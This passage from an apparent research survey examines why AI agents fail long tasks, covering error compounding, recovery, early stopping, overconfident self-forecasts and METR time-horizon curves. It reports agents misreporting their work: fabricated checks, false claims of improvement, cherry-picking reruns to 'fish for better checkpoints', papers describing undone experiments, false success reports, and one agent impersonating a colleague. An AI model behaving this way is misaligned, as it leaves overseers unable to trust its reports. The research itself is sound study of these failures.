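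- **Planning error:** the agent chooses the wrong actions or puts them in the wrong order, such as deleting a database backup before it has finished moving the data.
- **History error accumulation:** earlier mistakes lead to further ones.
- **Memory limitation:** the agent cannot keep or use all the information it needs.
- **Catastrophic forgetting:** the agent loses track of a requirement it had been given.

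A run can belong to more than one category. Wang, Bai and colleagues checked the model's labels against those of human experts on 40 runs. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.84 between the model and the experts but only 0.61 among the experts themselves, which suggests that the categories are hard to tell apart.

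Wang, Bai and colleagues found that planning and memory failures became dominant as tasks got longer. This supports the view that agents cannot do the work, but the study's design made that result likely. The longer tasks were also more complicated, because inserting steps adds decisions to plan and joining tasks together adds goals to remember. The study also had no failure category for stopping too soon. If an agent quit halfway through, the judge would presumably have classified the run as a planning or memory error.

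### Whether agents repair their mistakes

The share of errors that an agent repairs, r in the calculation above, is harder to measure than its error rate. *ReflectPO* (2026) provides one estimate for Qwen3-8B, a small model, on two benchmarks of extended tool use. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, read the runs and marked at least one error in 79% of them on one benchmark and 96% on the other. Qwen3-8B later repaired only 19% of its wrong steps. With an error rate of 1%, repairing that share would raise the length of task the agent can manage from 69 steps to 85. Larger models may well do better.

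Recovery also depends on whether anything alerts the agent to the mistake. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a benchmark where agents try to survive in a simulated world, most agents eventually got past explicit errors such as a rejected command, though often only after long trial and error. They had more trouble when no error message appeared, overlooking details from instructions they had read early on and skipping final steps that had no progress counter.

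Suppose an agent makes an error on 1% of steps. Half of the errors produce a message, and the agent repairs 95% of those. The other half are silent, and it repairs 10% of those. The agent then has a 50% chance of completing about 146 steps with no unrepaired errors. Repairing every error that produces a message would raise this only to 154 steps, but repairing half of the silent errors would raise it to 252. An agent can therefore look very good at debugging and still fail at long tasks because of silent errors.

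An analysis of failed runs suggests that agents often make wrong decisions even when they have the information they need. Wang, Wen and colleagues used Claude to trace 95 failed runs, nearly all by teams of agents answering research questions, to the earliest mistake that led to each failure. In the runs where they could measits position, that mistake typically came 18% of the way through. Wrong decisions by agents with adequate information were the most common kind, at 42%. Another 26% were fabrications, where an agent claimed to have established a fact or made a check when it had not.

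In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. One agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. When agents did respond to a problem, they usually retried or made a new plan but kept the false belief that had caused it, so the problem returned in another form.

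None of the responses in the 95 runs fully removed the original mistake, but the sample included only failed runs, so it left out any in which an agent repaired its mistake and succeeded. The figures therefore describe how unrepaired mistakes persist and can't be used to estimate how often agents recover. Wang, Wen and colleagues also had no humans check Claude's annotations, although in 59% of the runs they could compare, the mistake Claude identified was within one step of the one human annotators had earlier marked as decisive.

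Wang, Wen and colleagues also describe a run by another agent that shows how hard it can be to separate poor recovery from a lack of persistence. In a simulated software company, the agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and was still waiting for a reply 81 turns later, when the run ended. Its persistence was useless because it never checked whether the message had reached the right person.

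Claude labelled 22 of the 95 failed runs as premature termination, 44 as having missing or incomplete checks, and 33 as having repeated steps. A run could have several labels. Each run that stopped early also contained an earlier mistake that contributed to the failure, so more time alone might not have saved it.

Some failures fit neither explanation. Most of the runs came from a larger collection, which includes 58 runs by a system called Magentic-One. In 26 of those 58, the model provider's content filter blocked a request and crashed the run. In 25 of the 26, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

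The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) finds about 1.4 times as much work on coordinating several agents as on recovering from mistakes, although it regards recovery as the harder unsolved problem. One remedy is to return an agent to a point before its mistake, as Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) do in *AgentRewind*. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in 35 of their 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agent would have repeated it.

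### Research tasks without a known solution

Bad plans matter most when nobody can tell the agent what the right steps are. In October 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI reported a test of whether agents could invent a new way of training language models (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave 3,000 hours on graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models, to each of two agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. The agents had to improve on a strong existing method. Epoch AI compared their gains with those from a recent human invention that the agents had never seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

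GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% if we ignore how much it slowed down training. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although the agent claimed it had.

The way the agents used their time suggests that more of it would not have helped much. When they stopped making progress, both repeated almost identical training runs so that chance variation would make a useless method look better. Claude Fable 5 wrote that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. However, the agents could stop when they chose, so they may have left some useful work undone.

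Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, already knew of the human method from their training data but still did not match it, so a lack of ideas was not the whole problem either. GPT-6 Astra did best, using a partial reconstruction of the method. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several disappointing experiments. It may have stopped too soon, since the method was known to work. It may also have failed to find the fault in its implementation, in which case continuing would have helped only if it eventually found that fault.

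Agents also claim to have done research that they have not done. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) tested nine agents, each of which wrote 15 papers following up work by scientists at US national laboratories. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions the scientists had set, and 114 had integrity problems. Most often, the paper described work the agent had never done or gave figures that contradicted the agent's own records. The agent may have been unable to carry out the missing experiments or may not have bothered to, so these false claims do not clearly support either explanation.

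### Unused budgets and abandoned ideas

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, give the most detailed account of how an agent can work for days and still leave important work undone. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI. For each, the agent had up to six days, $3,000 to run the model and additional credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's work on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave one of the agent's papers a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

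The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and overcame every technical obstacle except one bug in the harness. When four rented machines kept crashing, one agent traced the crashes to a missing folder. Before the test, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they could not resolve. That did not happen, which is evidence against the simplest version of the compounding-error argument, at least for errors that are easy to notice.

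The agents did much worse at choosing what to investigate. They began with promising ideas, similar to those of the human researchers, but rejected them after small and unconvincing tests. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours. One had set aside 42 hours to explore different approaches but chose an approach after five. Kirgis and colleagues had anticipated this problem, so they told the agents to explore for longer and not to start writing in the first 48 hours. But another agent could waive the 48-hour rule if it judged that they had explored enough.

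Early stopping clearly played some part. The two agents spent only about 35% and 40% of their budgets for running the model, although Kirgis and colleagues had encouraged them to use the rest. However, the agent that spent 40% finished its first version with only three and a half of its 120 hours left, so it worked for almost the whole period but did less in that time than it could have.

When the original deadline arrived, Kirgis and colleagues gave both agents another 24 hours. One spent nine of them testing a new method, which failed decisively. The other submitted its final version with two hours left, and its own reviewing agent still recommended rejection. The extra day did not fix either paper. But both agents had committed to weak results before the extension, so this does not show whether an extra day of exploration at the start would have helped.

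Across about 15 rounds of revision, the agents' own AI reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of changing their approach. One reason may be that the reviews listed serious flaws alongside minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. The agents kept revising for days but did not recognise that the paper needed fundamental changes.

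This evidence comes from very few runs, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Another run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness, reproduced nearly all the same failures. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the agents failed because they lacked creativity, judged poorly or could not let go of an early conclusion. An agent that drops a good idea after one small test may be impatient, or it may not understand how little the test proved. A longer deadline would help an impatient agent only if it used the time to return to the idea, and neither agent did that with its extra day.

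## The case that knowing when to stop is itself a skill

A third position is that many early stops are errors of judgement. The agent is willing to go on and could do better, but it wrongly believes that the work is finished or that nothing more can improve it. For example, it may drop a good idea because it does not realise how little one small test proves. On this view, deciding when to stop is a separate skill, which a capable and willing agent may lack.

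If agents stop too soon because they have poor judgement, they should also make the opposite mistake and spend hours on work that cannot succeed. Timidity would explain only the early stopping.

Dividing failures into disposition and competence groups agents that are reluctant to continue with agents that see no reason to. In the invoice example, the 30 invoices lost because the agent stopped count as a disposition failure whether the agent knew about the failures and quit anyway or believed its program had read every invoice. A firmer instruction might be enough for an agent that knew, but one that believed its program was complete needs a test that includes handwritten invoices.

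### Three causes of an early stop

An agent may end a run early because it is unwilling to continue, even though it could tell that more work would help, or because it mistakenly thinks that more work would not help. It may also end a run without deciding to, through a slip in the turn-taking protocol, the rules by which the model and the harness hand control to each other. For example, the agent writes that it will test the handwriting next but issues no command, and the harness treats a message without a command as the end of the run.

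An evaluator could try to tell these causes apart with a few simple probes:

| Cause | If asked what could still improve | After a plain "keep working" | After learning its true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwillingness | Names real gaps | Makes progress, at least for a while | Still tends to stop |
| Mistaken belief | Says that little remains | Polishes or resubmits the same work | Returns to the parts that fail |
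| Protocol slip | Describes the step it was about to take | Takes that step | Takes that step |

Real cases will be less clear-cut, since even a plain "keep working" may correct an agent's mistaken belief as well as overcome its reluctance. The agent may also produce its account of what work remains to justify a decision to stop that it has already made, so an evaluator would do better to ask for that account throughout the run.

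On AutoLab, slips can be identified fairly well from the final messages. Zheng and colleagues found that other runs of the same model overtook about two thirds of the runs that ended in a slip and 40% of those that ended with a claim of completion.

Unwillingness and mistaken belief are harder to separate, because either can lead an agent to write that the work is done. In about a quarter of the runs that stopped early, the agent's final message claimed that it had reached an optimum or diminishing returns, compared with only 6% of runs that used the whole budget. This difference could arise because the belief caused agents to stop, or because agents tend to give a reason whenever they stop early.

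### When more time is worth its cost

To say that an agent stopped at the wrong moment, one needs an account of the right moment. Zheng and colleagues provide one with an optimal-stopping model, a mathematical description of when to keep trying for a better result and when to settle for the best so far. They divide a run into short steps. After each step the agent can stop and keep its best score, or pay a cost c for another step of time. If it continues, it has a probability p of reaching a new best, which raises its score by J points on average. Another step is therefore worth taking if

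p × J > c

The model assumes that the probability p never rises as the run goes on or as the dry spell (the time since the last new best) gets longer. It also assumes that the size J never shrinks as headroom grows. The length of the dry spell therefore helps predict when the next gain will come, and headroom predicts how large it will be.

Zheng and colleagues tested this by comparing a model's attempts with each other, as they had done to study when agents stop. Each doubling of the dry spell lowered the odds of a new best in the next step by 8% on AutoLab and 26% on FrontierSWE, although the AutoLab effect was small enough to be chance. The dry spell had no detectable effect on the size of the gain, but headroom had a large effect. When a run that was 10 points behind the model's other runs improved, its gain was 6.5 points larger on AutoLab and 8.7 points larger on FrontierSWE.

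At 35% of the budget, two runs of GLM-5.2 on the same AutoLab task had each gone about 10% of the budget without a new best score. One had a score of 65 and the other 91. The run at 65 gained another 22.7 points before it ended, and the run at 91 gained 1.0. A rule that stops every run after a fixed period without improvement would have ended both at the same point, and nearly all the points lost would have come from the lower-scoring run.

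To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose a step must add more than 1 point on average to be worth taking, and the chance of a new best is 20% just after an improvement and 10% after many steps without one. If a new best would add 20 points to the run at 65, another step would add 2 points on average even at the 10% chance, so the agent should continue. If a new best would add only 4 points to the run at 91, another step would add at most 0.8 points on average, so the agent should stop even if it has just improved.

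A much longer dry spell might cut the chance to 4%, and another step would then be worth 0.8 points to the run at 65. The model does not settle this case, because a new best would end the dry spell and make further gains more likely. Zheng and colleagues estimate that the dry spell changes the decision at only about 20% of steps on AutoLab and 28% on FrontierSWE.

They also tested the idea on the recorded runs by simulating a controller that ended a run when the expected gain from more time fell below a set threshold, and started a fresh run if the agent quit first. The controller estimated headroom from other models' scores on the task. When it used half the budget on average, it scored 5.9 points higher on AutoLab and 5.4 higher on FrontierSWE than the best simpler rules using the same share of the budget. A version that used the dry spell in place of headroom improved scores by less than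 half as much.

The controller helped persistent models most. On AutoLab, it raised the score of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which typically works almost to the deadline, by 14.2 points. The Claude, GPT and Gemini models stop earlier, and their scores changed by between −0.1 and 1.7 points. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, better judgement about stopping would therefore mostly mean abandoning some runs sooner and using the time elsewhere.

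It would be unfair to expect an agent to match this controller, which knows what other models have scored. An agent working alone has to estimate what score is reachable from its knowledge of the problem, and doing that well depends partly on competence. It also needs to know how much improvement justifies another hour of work. AutoLab and FrontierSWE don't deduct points for time used, so an agent aiming only for the highest score would keep working as long as it could still improve. An agent working for a paying user may be right to stop sooner, but it can't determine that threshold from a time limit alone.

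### How agents overrate their work

An agent that overestimates its score will underestimate how much it can still improve. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, November 2026) measured how much agents overestimate their scores on 26 engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. For example, agents design an electric aircraft or write a procedure that finds cheaper concrete frames for buildings. They can test their work on the cases provided, but the final score depends on hidden cases.

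A score of 0% means no improvement on the starting solution, and 100% is an estimate of the best attainable result. There is no pass mark, and the agent has to decide for itself what to test, which version to submit and whether to keep working. Claude Fable 5.2 did best of the 14 models tested, averaging 54.6%.

After each run, Cole and colleagues gave the same model the log and asked it to forecast the hidden score, along with a range that should contain the score 80% of the time. Every model overestimated its score, by 21 points on average, with errors ranging from 13 points for Beam 1.0 to 40 for Gemini 4 Argon. The ranges contained the true score in only 55% of runs. The score fell below the range in 44% of runs and almost never fell above it.

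A forecast made from a log might differ from what the agent believed when it submitted, but 89% of the logs contained an estimate from the run itself, such as a stated expectation or the result of a check the agent had built. Those estimates were 25 points too high.

Most of the agents' optimism was about cases they had not seen. Their work scored 18 points higher on the provided cases than on the hidden ones, but they expected a difference of only 5.5 points. On 14 tasks, they accurately predicted their scores on the provided cases but expected a drop of 7 points on the hidden ones, where the true drop was 20. On two tasks that required models to work on new machines or in new regions, agents forecast scores of 75 to 82 and got 24 to 33.

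These figures may exaggerate how optimistic agents are about ordinary work. Cole and colleagues rejected tasks that frontier agents did well on in trials, which probably favours tasks that are harder than they look.

Telling agents to check more did not help. Cole and colleagues took 192 finished pieces of work by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on the concrete-building task and a task about arranging program code in memory. They gave new runs of the same models one more hour to improve each piece. Half of these runs got a neutral instruction. The others were told to test every change against the existing version and resubmit that version if no change was better.

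Agents given this instruction resubmitted the original in 18% of runs, compared with 3% under the neutral instruction. But their scores differed by only −0.1 points, with a 95% interval from −1.8 to 1.7. In nearly nine out of ten runs that made the work worse, the score on the provided cases had held steady or risen, so the agents' checks against those cases could not reveal the problem.

The same blindness can directly cause an early stop. On a task to compress a record of database changes, Claude Opus 5.5 stopped about an hour early because it mistakenly believed that little was left to gain. It had not tried its program on larger or unfamiliar data. This example comes from an analysis of eight attempts by one model, so it does not show how common such stops are.

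Other stops by the same model had different reasons. Cole and colleagues read 720 of its runs on five tasks. On four of them, it typically stopped when it judged that too little time remained for another change and a full check. On the aircraft task, it used all 12 of its permitted test flights in every run and submitted soon afterwards, often with hours left. One agent wrote that it had about three hours but could not easily validate further changes without more flights. That agent did not claim that its design was as good as possible. It judged that it could no longer tell an improvement from a mistake, which is a sensible reason for caution. (It worked for longer on this task when the instructions stated a longer limit, however, so the shortage of flights was not the only reason.)

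### Continuing with work that cannot succeed

Agents also make the opposite mistake of continuing for too long. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether five models could tell when a task had become hopeless. The tasks were box-pushing puzzles, questions that require searching, real software bugs and a simulated warehouse business. They first recorded each run without enforcing a budget. They then replayed the record turn by turn, asking the same model either to estimate how much more it would need or to declare that it could not finish within the budget.

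The models were slow to predict failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Predictions of success dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

Even so, the warnings were useful. If a harness had ended each run at the model's first statement that success was impossible, it would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens that failed runs consumed. It would also have lowered overall success by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some of the runs it ended would have succeeded. GPT-5.2 Instant had the largest saving but also the highest false-alarm rate, at 6.6% of the points checked in successful runs. Claude Opus 4.7 had the smallest saving and a false-alarm rate of 2.2%.

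These are estimates from recorded runs, and two of the four environments had budgets of only a few thousand tokens. Savings were largest on the warehouse and software tasks and almost zero on the search questions, where runs were too short for a warning to come in time.

Lin and colleagues also found that success at a task correlated only weakly with skill at predicting it (about 0.35, where 1 is a perfect correlation). On the search questions, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded most often, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave more accurate ranges for the budget it still needed. This supports the idea that judging one's progress is a separate skill from doing the task, though with only five models the correlation is only a rough estimate.

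Stopping a run because of a warning partway through is riskier when the agent can easily change course. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to state their confidence at every step of long web-research tasks, and measured how well that confidence separated successful runs from failed ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the average was 0.85 at the end of a run but no better than 0.60 halfway through. At the halfway point, the agents were 77% confident on average, and 31% of the runs went on to succeed.

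Li and colleagues trace the weak early signal to agents that abandon one line of search for another. In one run, an agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches. The fourth combined the clues and led it to the right man, and it finished the run 95% confident. A harness that ended runs when confidence was falling would have stopped this one just before it succeeded.

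Confidence at the halfway point was more informative on coding tasks, where earlier actions leave lasting changes and agents switch approach less often. It scored 0.66 to 0.78 for the three models tested. Whether an agent can detect that it is failing therefore depends on the task as well as the agent. For web research, Li and colleagues got better results by letting the agent finish and restarting if its final confidence was low than by interrupting it partway, even with a similar number of steps.

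### Finishing the work and declaring it finished

Most benchmarks give one score for success, which cannot show whether an agent failed at the work or at recognising its result. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces VIGIL, a benchmark that scores the two separately. An agent moves through a simulated house, seeing only the view from where it stands. It might have to find an object, turn on a lamp or report whether something is open or closed. It is not told whether its actions worked, and it must end by reporting the state of the task.

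The first score, W, is the share of all attempts in which the house ends up in the required state. The second score, B, is the share of all attempts in which the agent also reports that state correctly. Two models with almost the same W can have very different B scores. Doubao-Seed-1.8 completed the work in 40.4% of attempts, and both completed and correctly reported it in 37.1%. InternVL3.5-38B completed the work in 39.9% of attempts, but both completed and correctly reported it in only 17.4%.

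InternVL3.5-38B's main error was failing to stop. In about half of the attempts where it reached the goal, it kept going until it ran out of steps, mostly by walking around the house. It would look as good as Doubao-Seed-1.8 on a benchmark that checked only the state of the house, but much less able to do the work than it is on one that required the agent to finish properly.

Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, had the opposite fault, making false reports in 69.9% of attempts. But its two scores were close, at 25.2% and 21.1%, because it rarely reached the goal and so had few successes to misreport. A small gap between W and B therefore does not prove good judgement.

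The tasks that asked only about an object's state give the clearest evidence, since the agent had nothing to change. GPT-5.4 met the conditions for success in 92.8% of these attempts but gave a correct final report in 72.0%. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 73.6% and 45.6%. These are failures to judge or report what is in view, and more persistence would not obviously fix them.

### Whether a mistaken belief is a habit

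Those who blame disposition can reply that a model's false belief that it has finished may come from training. If a model has learned from many examples that work ends with a confident summary, it may write one at about the usual point, whether or not the work is done. The claim to be finished would then be part of the habit of stopping rather than the reason for it.

VIGIL provides some support for this. In 65% to 88% of false reports of success, depending on the model, the agent had made no progress towards the goal, meaning it had neither moved closer to the object nor changed anything relevant. It is hard to see what evidence could have persuaded these agents that they had finished. Chen and colleagues accept that the agents may have misjudged the situation or may report success as a default way to end the task, and they cannot tell which from their test.

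Agents can also judge their work better than their forecasts suggest. On OWE-Bench, agents submitted versions that scored, on average, less than two points below the best they had produced in the same run. When Cole and colleagues used the agents' forecasts to choose among eight separate attempts at a task, they gained 41% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have brought. Agents that can rank their work this well and still stop early seem to have information that they do not use.

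However, ranking its attempts is not enough for an agent to decide when to stop. It may know that its fifth version is better than its fourth without knowing how good a tenth could be. Ranking lets it find its best score so far, but headroom also depends on the score it could still reach.

Agents' stated doubts are stronger evidence for the disposition side. In about half of the OWE-Bench runs, the agent mentioned a risk that its work would not hold up on new cases, which is a good reason to test further. But the forecasts from those runs were as inflated as the rest, so the agents may have written the warning as a formality.

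Training can change such judgements quickly. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on 794 examples from simple box-pushing puzzles. Its accuracy at judging whether it could still finish rose from 25.5% to about 90%. They conclude that the model already had the ability and needed only to learn how to express it. That may be too generous, because the training may also have taught the model something new about these puzzles. The low starting score is also hard to interpret. Half of the test cases were solvable, so guessing would have scored 50%, and 25.5% suggests that many of the original answers were not in a usable form. The model's estimates of how many tokens it still needed improved much less. Even after further training, the ranges it gave contained the true number only 47% of the time.

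If false reports were purely a habit, better information should not reduce them. Chen and colleagues tested this by telling agents when an object was out of reach or their path was blocked, without saying whether the task was complete. The share of attempts in which Claude Sonnet 4 made a false report fell by 23 percentage points, so many of its false reports had depended on not knowing that its actions had failed. But it more often ran out of steps without reporting, and its rate of correctly reported success rose by only 0.9 points. GPT-5.4's false-report rate fell by only 3.6 points, from 54% of attempts. Its false reports look more like a habit, unless the feedback left out information it needed.

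## What time-horizon measurements can and cannot show

Most of the evidence so far comes from individual runs on a few benchmarks. A time horizon instead summarises hundreds of runs on tasks that take people from a few seconds to more than a day. Researchers have tried to infer why agents fail from how success declines as tasks get longer, but a constant error rate and a constant quitting rate produce the same decline, as the arithmetic of compounding errors showed, and several other mechanisms could produce it too. Curves that track scores over the course of a run can at least separate how long agents work from how fast they improve.

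### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts by timing people on tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes the original set of 170, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, at about three seconds, is to identify which of four files is a shell script. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. This leaves out failed attempts, which are common. In HCAST, the largest part of the set, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts.

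Agents then attempt the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure, in which each model gets six independent runs at every task and a program scores the results. METR fits a logistic curve to these results, which relates the odds of success to the logarithm of the task's length. One way to write it is

p ÷ (1 − p) = (h ÷ t)ᵇ

where p is the probability that the agent completes a task of length t, h is its 50% time horizon, and b determines how steeply success declines. If b is 1, the odds halve each time the length doubles. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours would then complete 33% of four-hour tasks, 20% of eight-hour tasks and 80% of 30-minute tasks. Its 80% horizon would therefore be 30 minutes.

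A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people when they succeed, so an agent that submits a two-hour task after 20 minutes may have finished it.

### How fast horizons have grown

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report METR's latest figures in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. As of November 2026, horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours. The 27-hour figure comes from a new, harder set of tasks, so it is not directly comparable with the 50-minute figure.

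The older tasks had become too easy to measure the best models. METR warned that the tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

The human times are uncertain too. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 update, expanded the set to 228 tasks, including 31 of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR relied on an expert's estimate for 29% of tasks across the whole set.

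*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons of individual models were less certain than this growth rate. A systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

Task length also predicts difficulty for an AI better over some ranges than others. When Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line relationship between the two with a flexible curve, difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, though it rose fairly steadily elsewhere. If an agent made errors or quit at a fixed rate per minute and completed 98% of two-minute tasks, it would complete only 74% of 30-minute ones. For these short tasks, the kind of work seems to matter more than its length.

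### What METR records about early stopping

METR's agents can work until they reach a token or time limit. Before the main test, METR tries each model on a small, separate set of tasks, chooses a harness and makes changes to deal with "spurious failures", which are easy to fix. According to METR's 2024 guidelines, these include some early submissions. So METR may have removed some early stopping before it measures a horizon.

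After the main test, METR checks whether agents cheated and whether they had enough tokens. The token check catches limits that are too tight, but not agents that left most of their budget unused. The published procedure includes no special rule for early submissions and no count of runs in which the agent gave up. An unfinished submission presumably counts as an ordinary failure, regardless of why the agent submitted it.

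Kwa and colleagues sorted a small sample of failed runs by type of failure. They classed 8 of 31 failures by a version of GPT-4 as premature abandonment, and 16 of 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. Failures from repeating the same unsuccessful action fell from 12 to 2. The rise in abandonment does not necessarily mean that o1 was quicker to quit. O1 could solve more of the easier tasks, so its failures came from harder ones, and when one type of failure becomes rare, the others make up a larger share. We also cannot tell from this classification whether an abandoned run could have succeeded.

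METR also compared two harnesses when it moved from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, a widely used alternative. Two of the five models tested, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better in Vivaria. METR estimated o3's time horizon on the original tasks at 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect, but on the expanded set the estimates were 116 and 119 minutes. Prompts and tools differed between the harnesses, so even the larger gap is weak evidence of whether o3 stopped too soon.

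### The half-life model

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed a simple explanation for METR's curves. If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a person, its success rate falls exponentially with task length, and its 50% time horizon is its half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

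The hazard of failure would be constant if a long task were a chain of smaller ones and failing any of them ruined the whole. Ord took the good fit to METR's data as indirect evidence that tasks do work this way and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. People's success declined more slowly than a constant hazard predicts. They completed about half of tasks at 1.5 hours, which implies about 6% at 12 hours, but they actually completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed steps, or that the figures might mix people of different ability.

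The model makes a precise prediction about reliability. If success is e^(−λt), where λ is the hazard, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is

ln(0.8) ÷ ln(0.5) = 0.322

whatever the value of λ. METR's published pairs can test this. Ord gives the pair for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, relays METR's figures for o3 and GPT-5 and the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4, whose 50% horizon appears in METR's January 2026 update.

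| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by a constant hazard | 80% horizon measured | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 28 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.23 |
| o3 | 92 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |

Ord considered the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet close enough to the constant-hazard prediction, given the noise in the data. But all four ratios are below it, and Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth of 50% horizons across the models they tested. This means agents fail more often on short tasks than a constant hazard would predict from their 50% horizon.

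In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data, in which the probability of success is e^(−(t/s)ᵏ). Here s sets the timescale, and the hazard falls as the task proceeds if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Ord concluded that an agent's risk of failure falls as the agent gets further into a task.

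### How differences between tasks change the curve

Differences in task difficulty could also explain these results, without a falling hazard. Ord had pointed out in a footnote to the original article that some tasks may be harder than others per minute of human time. If so, the hazard can appear to fall in the overall curve even if it is constant within every task.

Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with an agent half-life of 30 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of eight hours. The agent's overall success rate is then 80% on tasks of about 20 minutes and 50% on tasks of about 91 minutes, almost exactly the figures METR reported for o3. At 20 minutes, the agent completes many tasks of both kinds. At several hours, it fails nearly all the hard ones, so its successes come almost entirely from easy ones. The average hazard falls over time because more of the surviving runs are on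 easy tasks. On any given task, the agent is as likely to fail in the fifth hour, if it is still running, as in the first.

GPT-5's success rate varies widely among tasks of similar length. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had the same half-life of 137 minutes, six runs would all succeed or all fail on only 3% to 7% of these tasks.

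Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that when b in METR's formula is 1 or less, a mixture of constant hazards can produce the curve exactly, and so can a mixture of hazards that rise during each task or a mixture of hazards that fall. More data of the same kind would not show which explanation is right, because all three predict the same success rate at every task length. A b of 1 or less means that the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for Claude Opus 4, o3 and GPT-5.

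Repeated runs of the same task help show how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If they differ greatly, two runs of one task will usually have the same result, but if they are equally difficult, the results will agree only as often as they would by chance. In Zhao's model, the hazard has the same shape for all tasks but is multiplied by a different constant for each. Two runs of a task have twice the total hazard of one, so the chance that both succeed equals the chance that a single run succeeds on a task 2^(1/k) times as long.

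When an agent with b = 0.8 attempts tasks at its 50% horizon twice each, both runs succeed 33% of the time if the hazard within a task falls (k = 0.8), 36% if it is constant (k = 1), and 43% if it rises (k = 2). The single-run curve is the same in all three cases. Zhao describes an anonymous study that used METR's repeated runs to correct for differences between tasks and found values of k above 1. On that estimate, the hazard rises as the agent gets further into a task, the opposite of what Ord concluded.

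This correction itself assumes that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a version of this assumption by giving Qwen3-8B chains of arithmetic. The model started from a given number and at each step multiplied by a number from one list and added a number from another. Each of the 100 chains had a 24-step version and a 48-step version with the same first 24 steps, and the model attempted each version eight times.

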